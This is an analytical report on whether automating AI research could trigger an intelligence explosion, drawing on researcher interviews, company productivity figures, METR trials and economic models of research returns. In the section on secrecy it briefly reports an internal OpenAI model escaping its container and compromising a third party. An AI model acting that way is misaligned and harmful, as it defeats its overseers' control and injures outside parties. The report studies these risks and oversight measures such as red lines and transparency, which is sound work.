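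Some of the suggested milestones were already weak tests at the time of the interviews. Field lists top results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the AI Scientist's workshop paper among the milestones AI has passed "since the interviews". But Participant 1 cited the Olympiad results in an interview, and the workshop was part of a conference held in April 2025, before the interviews began.

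### Companies and universities

Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. There were exceptions, such as Participant 13, a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. With at most seven people in one group and nine in the other, the difference could easily be partly due to chance.

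Participants' accounts of their workplaces are better evidence of a divide. Participant 7 said that leaders at the companies encourage discussion of these scenarios, while academics worry that they could lose funding for discussing them. Participant 18, a PhD student, said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Field reports three explanations from the interviews: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, company researchers have watched progress from close up, and companies have a financial interest in exaggerating. Outsiders should move toward company researchers' view if those researchers are more confident because they have seen more, but their confidence is very weak evidence if believers simply take jobs there.

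The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, but later events favor the company researchers, at least on automation. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26% of its internal AI R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* This figure doesn't resolve participants' doubts about compounding.

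### "All but two"

One number from the study changed its meaning as it spread.

| Source | How many | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues, on terminology | All but two | Were comfortable discussing or speculating about an intelligence explosion |
| IEEE Spectrum | All but two | "Entertained the notion" |
| Semafor | All but two | Said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion |
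| Field and colleagues, on constraints | All but one | Acknowledged that autonomous improvement was possible |
| Field and colleagues, on risk | Only two | Clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement |

In the original passage, Field and colleagues write that nearly everyone was willing to talk about an explosion as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research. The two exceptions, Participants 15 and 20, "did not like the term". Hutson's wording is similar. Semafor presented the participants' willingness to discuss an explosion as a statement that it could happen. People can speculate about something they consider very unlikely, especially when an interviewer asks them to.

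Semafor may still have come fairly close to what participants believed, since only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But Field and colleagues don't identify those two, so we can't tell whether they are the people who disliked the term. It's also unclear how two people could dismiss self-improvement when all but one acknowledged that it was possible. Perhaps one of them thought it was possible in principle but wouldn't happen in practice. In August 2026 Field went further than the paper, writing that the researchers "do not disagree about whether recursive AI improvement is possible", although by the paper's count at least two did.

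### Would companies keep their best models secret?

Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. In the results, they report clear answers from only 20 people, of whom ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six expected something more complicated.

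Even adding the ten and the six gives only 16. The abstract's broader wording, which includes governments and a gradual trend, may explain the difference. Field and colleagues don't discuss the difference, but they do publish the question and categories behind the figure of half of 20, so that figure is safer.

The most common argument for secrecy, in 12 transcripts, was that releasing a model that speeds up AI research would help competitors. Compute came up in 10 transcripts, because chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. Participant 10, who had left a frontier company, suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1,000,000 in salaries. If so, the company would have to charge customers ten times the cost of the compute to make selling access as valuable as using the model internally.

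Money was also the main argument on the other side. Participant 23, a startup founder, said the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need to show investors growing revenue. The possibility that governments would step in came up in seven transcripts, and Participant 4 imagined an FBI raid.

Participant 18 expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and use it to train cheaper models for sale. This would bring in revenue while making it harder for competitors to copy the original by training on its outputs.

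Field cites GPT-4 as a precedent for secrecy because OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing it, but delaying a product to test it is different from withholding it to get ahead in research. A more relevant example is the internal-only OpenAI model that, by Field's account, broke out of its container in July 2026 and compromised a third party. This shows why Participant 25 called internal deployment a "big risk factor". Outsiders have much less information about a model that only its developer uses.

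### Red lines and transparency

Field defined a red line for participants as a limit that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when AI crosses it. One existing proposal, from an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing, is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Participants were split on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

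The first problem is deciding what counts. A government can easily check whether a model has reached a certain benchmark score, but a high score may have little to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better but is much harder to measure. One participant noted that even a compiler optimization might count as AI improving itself. The Beijing rule would presumably allow AlphaEvolve's changes to compiler-optimized code, since human experts checked them. It's less clear whether the rule would require people to approve each of the thousands of changes tried during a search.

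Participant 5, at a frontier company, thought that checking compliance with red lines would be "a nightmare". Timing is also difficult because, according to Participant 10, a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would not help when people needed it. Participant 8, who had left a frontier company, described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", meaning that a crude rule leaves little room for argument.

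Field and colleagues write in the abstract that almost all participants favored transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much AI research a company has automated. In the results, they count only five who clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often saying so without being asked. Many more may have favored both, but the paper gives no count. In the August essay, Field writes that participants "universally agreed" on giving the government and the public more visibility. Broad support is plausible, since reporting is much less of a burden on companies than stopping, but five clear statements aren't enough to establish it.

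Participant 25 wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring instead of hard red lines, but red lines would also need reporting. Half of the participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their most capable research models internal. If companies do, a government without access to those models couldn't tell when one had crossed a red line.

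## Language models that help build their successors, from February 2026

The researchers Field interviewed in 2025 mostly described a future they expected. Five months later, in February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which its staff had built with help from early versions of the model. Those versions helped debug the training run, manage deployment and interpret test results.

In two examples from the announcement, a person decided what needed explaining and the model did much of the analysis. One researcher wanted to know how much more GPT-5.3-Codex got done per turn. The model wrote a few simple text-matching rules to detect clarifying questions, progress on the task, and pleased or annoyed replies from users, then ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report. In the other, early testing had produced strange data. A data scientist worked with the model to build better charts,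 and Codex summarized thousands of data points in under three minutes.

OpenAI doesn't mention the model choosing its own architecture, training data or goals. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines saying "Codex built itself" an overstatement, since some other software companies were using AI for similar jobs. That correction is fair, but OpenAI got a better debugger out of the work, which doesn't usually happen when an ordinary software company debugs its product with AI.

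It's unclear how much Codex helped. OpenAI writes of a "powerful acceleration" but gives no estimate of the time saved. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, against 64.0% for the previous Codex model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 56.8%, against 56.4% for the previous model. To find out how much of these gains came from Codex's help, OpenAI would have had to develop the model a second time without that help.

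### Who writes Anthropic's code

Anthropic published far more numbers in mid-2026. According to its *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Most of this increase was recent. METR researcher Kwa (2026) notes that output per person was 2.5 times the 2024 level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times that level in the first quarter of 2026.

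The two headline figures seem inconsistent. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024. Eight times as much is 800 lines, and if Claude wrote 80% of them, the remaining 160 are still more than the engineer used to write. Anthropic's engineers are surely not typing more code by hand than in 2024, and one employee reported having written none for about five months. The figures differ from what one would expect because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code and other automatic tools produce some of the rest. Claude's true share is therefore probably higher than 80%, and Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more when they include experimental code.

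But even a share of 100% wouldn't show how much faster the work goes. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, have written nearly all machine code for decades, and programmers still have plenty to do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers whose AI tools write 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

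In Anthropic's own best example, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But without Claude, presumably nobody would have spent four years on this, so Anthropic gained a more reliable product but not four extra years of work on its most important projects. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

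The code seems to work. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude Code succeeded without corrections in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, though another copy of Claude judged the sessions. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

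According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. This problem affects Anthropic's figures less, because they count only code that the company accepted. Many of its employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree.

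### When someone else sets the goal

Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original code four times faster.

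Anthropic points out that real training wouldn't speed up by anything like 52 times, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. AlphaEvolve made Google's kernel only 23% faster, because experts had already tuned it. Comparing the models over time is more informative, because they all started from the same code. In eleven months they went from somewhat worse than a skilled person to much better.

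The exercise has an exact score, like the problems people give AlphaEvolve. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a project closer to real research. A group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The measure compares three results. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score for a method is

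share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the weak model gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap, which would be a score of 64.6% in this example. The agents recovered 97%, which would be 79.4%. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

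The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a normal week. The computing cost roughly $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour, so a laboratory could easily afford the extra time. People had also chosen the problem and written a scoring rubric that the agents could keep testing ideas against. The method the agents found didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The result is strong evidence that agents can search well for a solution once people have made success measurable, but weaker evidence that they can find methods that work outside the experiment.

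### Choosing the next step

Most research problems don't come with a score, and researchers have to keep deciding what to try next, often with little evidence. Anthropic tried to measure how well Claude makes these decisions. It examined real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as why a model did badly on a benchmark, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track.

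Anthropic showed a model only the work up to the detour and asked what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of cases. Mythos Preview did so in 64%.

Anthropic had picked these moments because the human choice left room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

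The two results together allow a rough estimate of how the model would do over a whole project. If b is the share of decisions that are detours, the model's suggestion is the better one in

0.64 × b + 0.20 × (1 − b)

of all cases. If a researcher goes astray in one decision out of five, this comes to 29%. The model would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. The estimate is rough partly because Anthropic gives the 20% for its models in general and not for Mythos Preview alone.

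The judging may also favor the model, because the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but nobody tried the model's suggestion. If that suggestion would have led to a different dead end, the judge might not have known. Anthropic's second set of moments shows that the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever a model suggests, but those moments can't remove this advantage.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since both models were tested on the same moments. The difference is about 17 wins out of 129, so some of it could be luck. A model that often suggests a better approach when a researcher is making a mistake could already be useful as a second opinion, as long as the researcher can tell when to follow its advice.

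### OpenAI's account of its own research

OpenAI's researchers took up agents quickly. OpenAI reports that in June 2026 the median user in its research department generated 56 times as much output with Codex as in November 2025. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at the prices outside developers pay, which would come to more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest 10% of users each used more than $7,000 a day.

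The median had been around $150 in early July. Software developer Willison (2026) guesses that it then rose so steeply because employees had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI also compares how long agents and people work. In mid-August, agents in its research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the people's. The comparison measures running time, not results, so a researcher who keeps three agents busy all day reaches three agent-days even if two of them produce nothing useful.

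Some evidence suggests that the agents did useful work. Researchers contributed code faster, and in August the number of experiments per experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power also grew a lot over that period, so the agents can't account for the whole increase. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw fewer visitors, and one team stopped holding them. The drop in visitors is modest evidence, but it is harder to inflate than a count of lines of code, because researchers would presumably have kept asking for help if the agents hadn't solved their problems.

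OpenAI concluded that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The agents still need a lot of help. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so a task counted as successful was often one where someone had noticed a mistake and corrected it. OpenAI's figures include only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and another AI system classified them.

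High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. This is some evidence that people still do the planning, but the amount of text is a poor measure of who plans, because a decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating directly that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

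### Why people misjudge how much AI helps

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds this estimate plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what the 4x figure would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up to have every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, without burnout or loss of quality. The author would expect powerful AI much sooner if this were true.

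There is good reason to distrust such estimates. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal odds. The programmers completed 246 tasks.

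The programmers had to describe each task before the coin toss. This matters because AI might otherwise have led them to break one task into three, or to write twice as much code for the same purpose, and either would have looked like extra productivity. The trial measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts had also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

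The slowdown result is out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were far weaker than the models of 2026, and they already knew their projects extremely well. The gap between what they felt and what METR measured is more likely to have lasted, since better models don't necessarily make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had been in the first trial, and with AI they now took 18% less time. The 47 new programmers took 4% less. Both results are uncertain enough that AI could have slowed the programmers slightly. If the ten really did save 18%, they worked 1.22 times as fast, far less than four times.

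By then, though, the trial was probably underestimating how much AI helped. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some too. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise have taken 20. Leaving out such tasks removes the cases where AI helps most. Some programmers also worked on something else while their agents ran, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

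METR concluded that programmers were probably working faster with AI than a year earlier, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much faster. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speedups between 5% and 25% depending on the tasks and programmers, though it can't account for tasks that nobody submitted.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers, using more careful questions that covered the value of their work as well as its speed. The median answer was that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

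Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could check the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

Self-reports can also make AI look weaker than it is. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45%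 had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

The survey's opening line also told employees that Anthropic would use it in deciding whether to rule out a dangerous level of capability. Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic contacted these five for clarification, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. One participant had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. But it based that judgment on its own tests and on months of public use, because the survey provided so little evidence.

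### From more code to more research

Since self-reports are so unreliable, Kwa tried to work out the gain from the eightfold increase in code. His model treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning, reading and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. If code increases by a factor of 8 and the other work stays the same, research output increases by a factor of 8^β. With β at 0.5, that factor is about 2.8.

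The model relies on an assumption about how the two kinds of work combine. More code might be nearly useless without more planning, or it might replace some of the planning. Kwa tried a range of assumptions, and the answer stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9. If extra code is of little use by itself, people would have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become far faster, about 23 times as fast in one of Kwa's cases. Coding would then take up only 17% of their time, leaving the rest for the other work.

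The answer depends much more on β, which Kwa set at half because people he asked found that reasonable. At 0.3 the gain would be 1.9, and at 0.7 it would be 4.3. The quality of the code matters too. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers with access to AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task, a very uncertain estimate. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times and the gain about 2.1. Kwa also considers that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and that people may write code because it has become fun. His central estimate is a gain of about 2.5.

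This is probably the most careful estimate available from the public figures, and it is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. It covers only coding, so it would be too low if AI also helps with the other half of the job. Because AI progress also depends on compute, researchers who get 2.5 times as much done speed it up by a smaller factor. On one formula that Kwa cites, a gain of 2.83 per researcher speeds up progress by a factor of 1.77. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the acceleration was "well short of" a doubling.

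### What is left for people to do

Anthropic compares Claude's progress to a career. A new employee gets a specific job, such as fixing a broken button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down, and chooses the method. The most senior people decide which problems are worth solving. By mid-2026 Claude could often do the second kind of work, but Anthropic says large gaps remained in the third. In the improvement loop, people still set the goal and defined success, while Claude proposed most of the changes and tested them.

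The last step of the loop, deciding what to keep, was under the most strain. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code and everyone now produces eight times as much, reviewing it with the same care takes the whole working day. Anthropic confirms that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before the company merges it. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that caused earlier failures of the claude.ai website.

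In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR points out that AI progress could speed up enormously if AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis, even if people still chose the overall direction. Progress with humans in the loop could therefore be slow or fast, depending on how often the work has to wait for them.

Jeff Clune describes the human role as changing in stages, from team lead to overseer. A team lead hands out the work, reads the results and corrects mistakes along the way, while an overseer leaves all of that to the system and steps in when something looks wrong. By OpenAI's figures, its researchers are much closer to team leads, since they intervened in more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded.

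Overseeing a model's work may be harder than it sounds, because people usually learn to judge a kind of work by doing it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". People who no longer write code or run experiments may gradually lose the knowledge they need to notice a bad result.

Models have also begun to take over some of the work of supervising training. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said this was its first model for which other models had played a significant role in that work, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

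## Whether the gains compound: the arguments of 2026

By 2026 AI was clearly speeding up AI research, but an intelligence explosion also requires each gain to make the next one come sooner. If AI tools doubled the pace of research just once, ten years of progress would take five, but the pace would not keep rising. In 2013 Yudkowsky expressed the condition for an explosion as a k above 1. Economists who study AI now mostly use a related number, r, the returns to research effort, because they can try to estimate it from data.

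### A model of research returns

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a developer gets out of a fixed amount of compute. S doubles when better methods let the same chips run twice as many equally capable AI workers. The usual model, which economists first used for technology in general, is

growth rate of S = constant × (research input)^a × S^(−b)

The exponent a measures how much extra research helps. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. It is probably lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research input rises.

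As long as people do the research, better software adds little to the research input. Once AI does all of it, the number of AI researchers that a company can run grows in proportion to S, so S can take the place of research input in the formula:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(a − b)

If a is larger than b, the ratio r = a/b is above 1 and growth speeds up as software improves. Two made-up cases show the difference. In both, the first doubling takes six months.

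| | a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | a = 0.35, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling | 0.87 times the last | 1.11 times the last |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 15 months |
| Ten doublings, about 1,000-fold | 35 months | 100 months |

An r below 1 rules out an explosion but still allows a great deal of change. With r at 0.7, progress keeps slowing down, but software still becomes 1,000 times better in a little over eight years.

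If r stayed at 1.5, each doubling would take so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into less than four years. That can't happen, and hardly anyone in the debate thinks it will. Software must eventually run into physical limits, and r will then fall below 1. The practical question is how far software can improve before that.

The model includes the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labor explosion. He treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could also make their successors smarter. But nobody has a good way to convert intelligence into a number of researchers, and a million mediocre researchers might never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would have.

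### Estimates of r

The oldest objection to an explosion is that ideas get harder to find, as Chollet argued. The model already includes this, since b is positive in both cases above. The objection holds only if the difficulty grows faster than the workforce can offset.

The best-known estimates are by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. In their method, when progress has been steady, r is the number of times software has doubled divided by the number of times research input has doubled. If software doubled 12 times while research input doubled 10 times, r is 1.2.

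Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to GovAI. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

The data behind these estimates are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by the number of people publishing papers in each field, which leaves out work borrowed from other fields, such as the computer vision techniques used in language models. If the omitted research grew more slowly than the research they counted, the true r is higher. A more serious problem is that compute grew rapidly over the same years. Some methods, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips, in which case the true r is lower. Most estimates also leave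 out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

GovAI's September 2026 paper uses these estimates to work out how fast an explosion might be. Alan Chan of GovAI wrote it with 21 others, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jeff Clune. Averaging over the three fields gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements alone currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would then take

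4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

and by that time progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This projection assumes full automation, no other bottlenecks and a constant r. It also depends on a and b separately. An a of 1.40 is hard to believe, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months. Software would also have to improve more than 100,000-fold to get there, instead of a few hundredfold, so it would be much more likely to reach some limit first.

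The formula gives absurd results if taken literally at the moment of automation. GovAI estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers on its existing chips. The chips can produce roughly 10^13 word fragments a day, and a model uses about 500,000 for a day's worth of research. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, and GovAI allows for a tenfold error either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. If the workforce grew 1,000-fold and a were 1.40, progress would be about 16,000 times faster, and the next doubling of software would take 12 minutes.

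GovAI avoids this by starting from today's pace, and warns that the model may not hold for such enormous amounts of labor. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year. The estimates of r are very poor evidence about the speed of an explosion, but they are some evidence that ideas getting harder to find wouldn't by itself prevent one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also reached that conclusion.

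### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. A company could have 20 million AI researchers and no more chips than before. Forethought's simulations of an intelligence explosion explicitly hold compute constant. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to more compute and half to better software, so without more compute, software would have to improve twice as fast as it does now just to keep AI progress at its recent pace.

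How much the shortage of chips matters depends on whether researchers can make up for it by thinking harder. Suppose they partly can, and

research input = labor^(1/3) × compute^(2/3)

The exponents follow from Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If labor grows and compute doesn't, research input grows only as the cube root of labor. This divides r by three, so its range falls from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6. One plausible assumption about compute is therefore enough to change all three central estimates from explosion to fizzle.

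Compute could also be a harder limit than this. In another standard formula, extra labor helps less and less until it stops helping at all. With equal weights for labor and compute, one version is

research input = (½ × labor^(−0.2) + ½ × compute^(−0.2))^(−5)

If labor and compute both start at 1, research input is 1. As labor grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero, and research input rises to (½)^(−5), or 32. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought similarly gets a maximum speed-up of about 30 for an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers.

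A thirtyfold speed-up would compress a year of software progress into 12 days. So even if compute sets a firm limit, it may be high enough to allow an intelligence explosion, meaning years of advances in months. But the result is very sensitive to the exponent. If it were −1 instead of −0.2 (and the exponent outside the bracket −1 instead of −5), unlimited labor would only double research input.

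Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labor substitutes for compute. They fitted two versions of the model to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Researchers can readily replace compute in one version but hardly at all in the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. GovAI takes the second result to mean that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if that assumption is right.

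In Whitfill and Wu's second version, more efficient software doesn't solve the problem, even though it lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. Suppose a company can run ten experiments a year at the size of its best model. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twenty experiments of the old size, but its best model will also be twice as large, measured by what the training achieves, so it can still run only ten at the new size.

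The outcome then depends on whether small experiments show how large models will perform. Developers already use very small models to make such predictions, and AI researchers might get better at this. But the transformer's advantage was relatively small at low compute, so a laboratory that could afford only small tests might have underrated it. Experiments that give many researchers different compute budgets could help settle the question, though testing at the largest scale would cost as much as training a frontier model.

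### Data

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet, and GovAI expects that supply to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. People can write extra training examples, but they may struggle to show a model how to do something better than any person can.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way around a shortage of data. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from those. This method suits AI research because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow, noisy experiment on living cells. The shortage might therefore do little to slow AI's progress at AI research while holding it back in other fields.

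*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow from broad capabilities for a similar reason. AI might become much better at optimizing AI systems without becoming much better at most of the work people pay for. Such an acceleration would be real, but people outside the laboratories might hardly notice it.

### Tasks that resist automation

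A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project needs 100 hours of work, and AI can do 80 of them ten times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as before. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of 5.

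The law also limits compounding. Doubling the AI's speed-up from 10 times to 20 raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 times to 4.2, a gain of 17%. The next doubling adds only 9%. As long as the share of work that AI can do stays at 80%, each improvement in AI contributes less to the next.

But the share of the work that AI can do may rise. At 95%, the ceiling would be a 20-fold speedup, and at 99% it would be 100-fold. GovAI cites a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which automation produces explosive growth if it spreads fast enough in both software and hardware research, even while some tasks are not yet automated. This shows that an explosion is possible in principle, but there is little data on which tasks will remain unautomated, or for how long.

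One candidate is deciding what a research question requires. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received questions from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. The agents had to design experiments, run them and draw conclusions, and the researchers who had written the papers graded the results. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but they used feedback badly and persisted with approaches that had obviously failed.

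Salvaggio argues that recent gains have mostly been on tasks where a program can check the answer, and that they may not carry over to the rest of research. The study supports him, and it tests open-ended research better than a coding benchmark does. It's less clear how long the weakness will last. GovAI points to evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, which is a large part of knowing when to give up. Running the same test on several generations of models would help most, because a weakness that shrinks with each generation is a much smaller obstacle than one that stays the same.

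### Long training runs

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. Even if AI researchers had all their ideas in an afternoon, they would still have to wait for the new model to finish training before it could help them build the next one.

Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, as physicists do for chain reactions. He illustrates its importance with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In the model, AI researchers make computers faster, and faster computers make the researchers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, and after four years the speed is infinite. If no doubling can take less than three months, there are only five doublings in the same four years, which make the computers 32 times as fast. After that, the speed doubles every three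 months.

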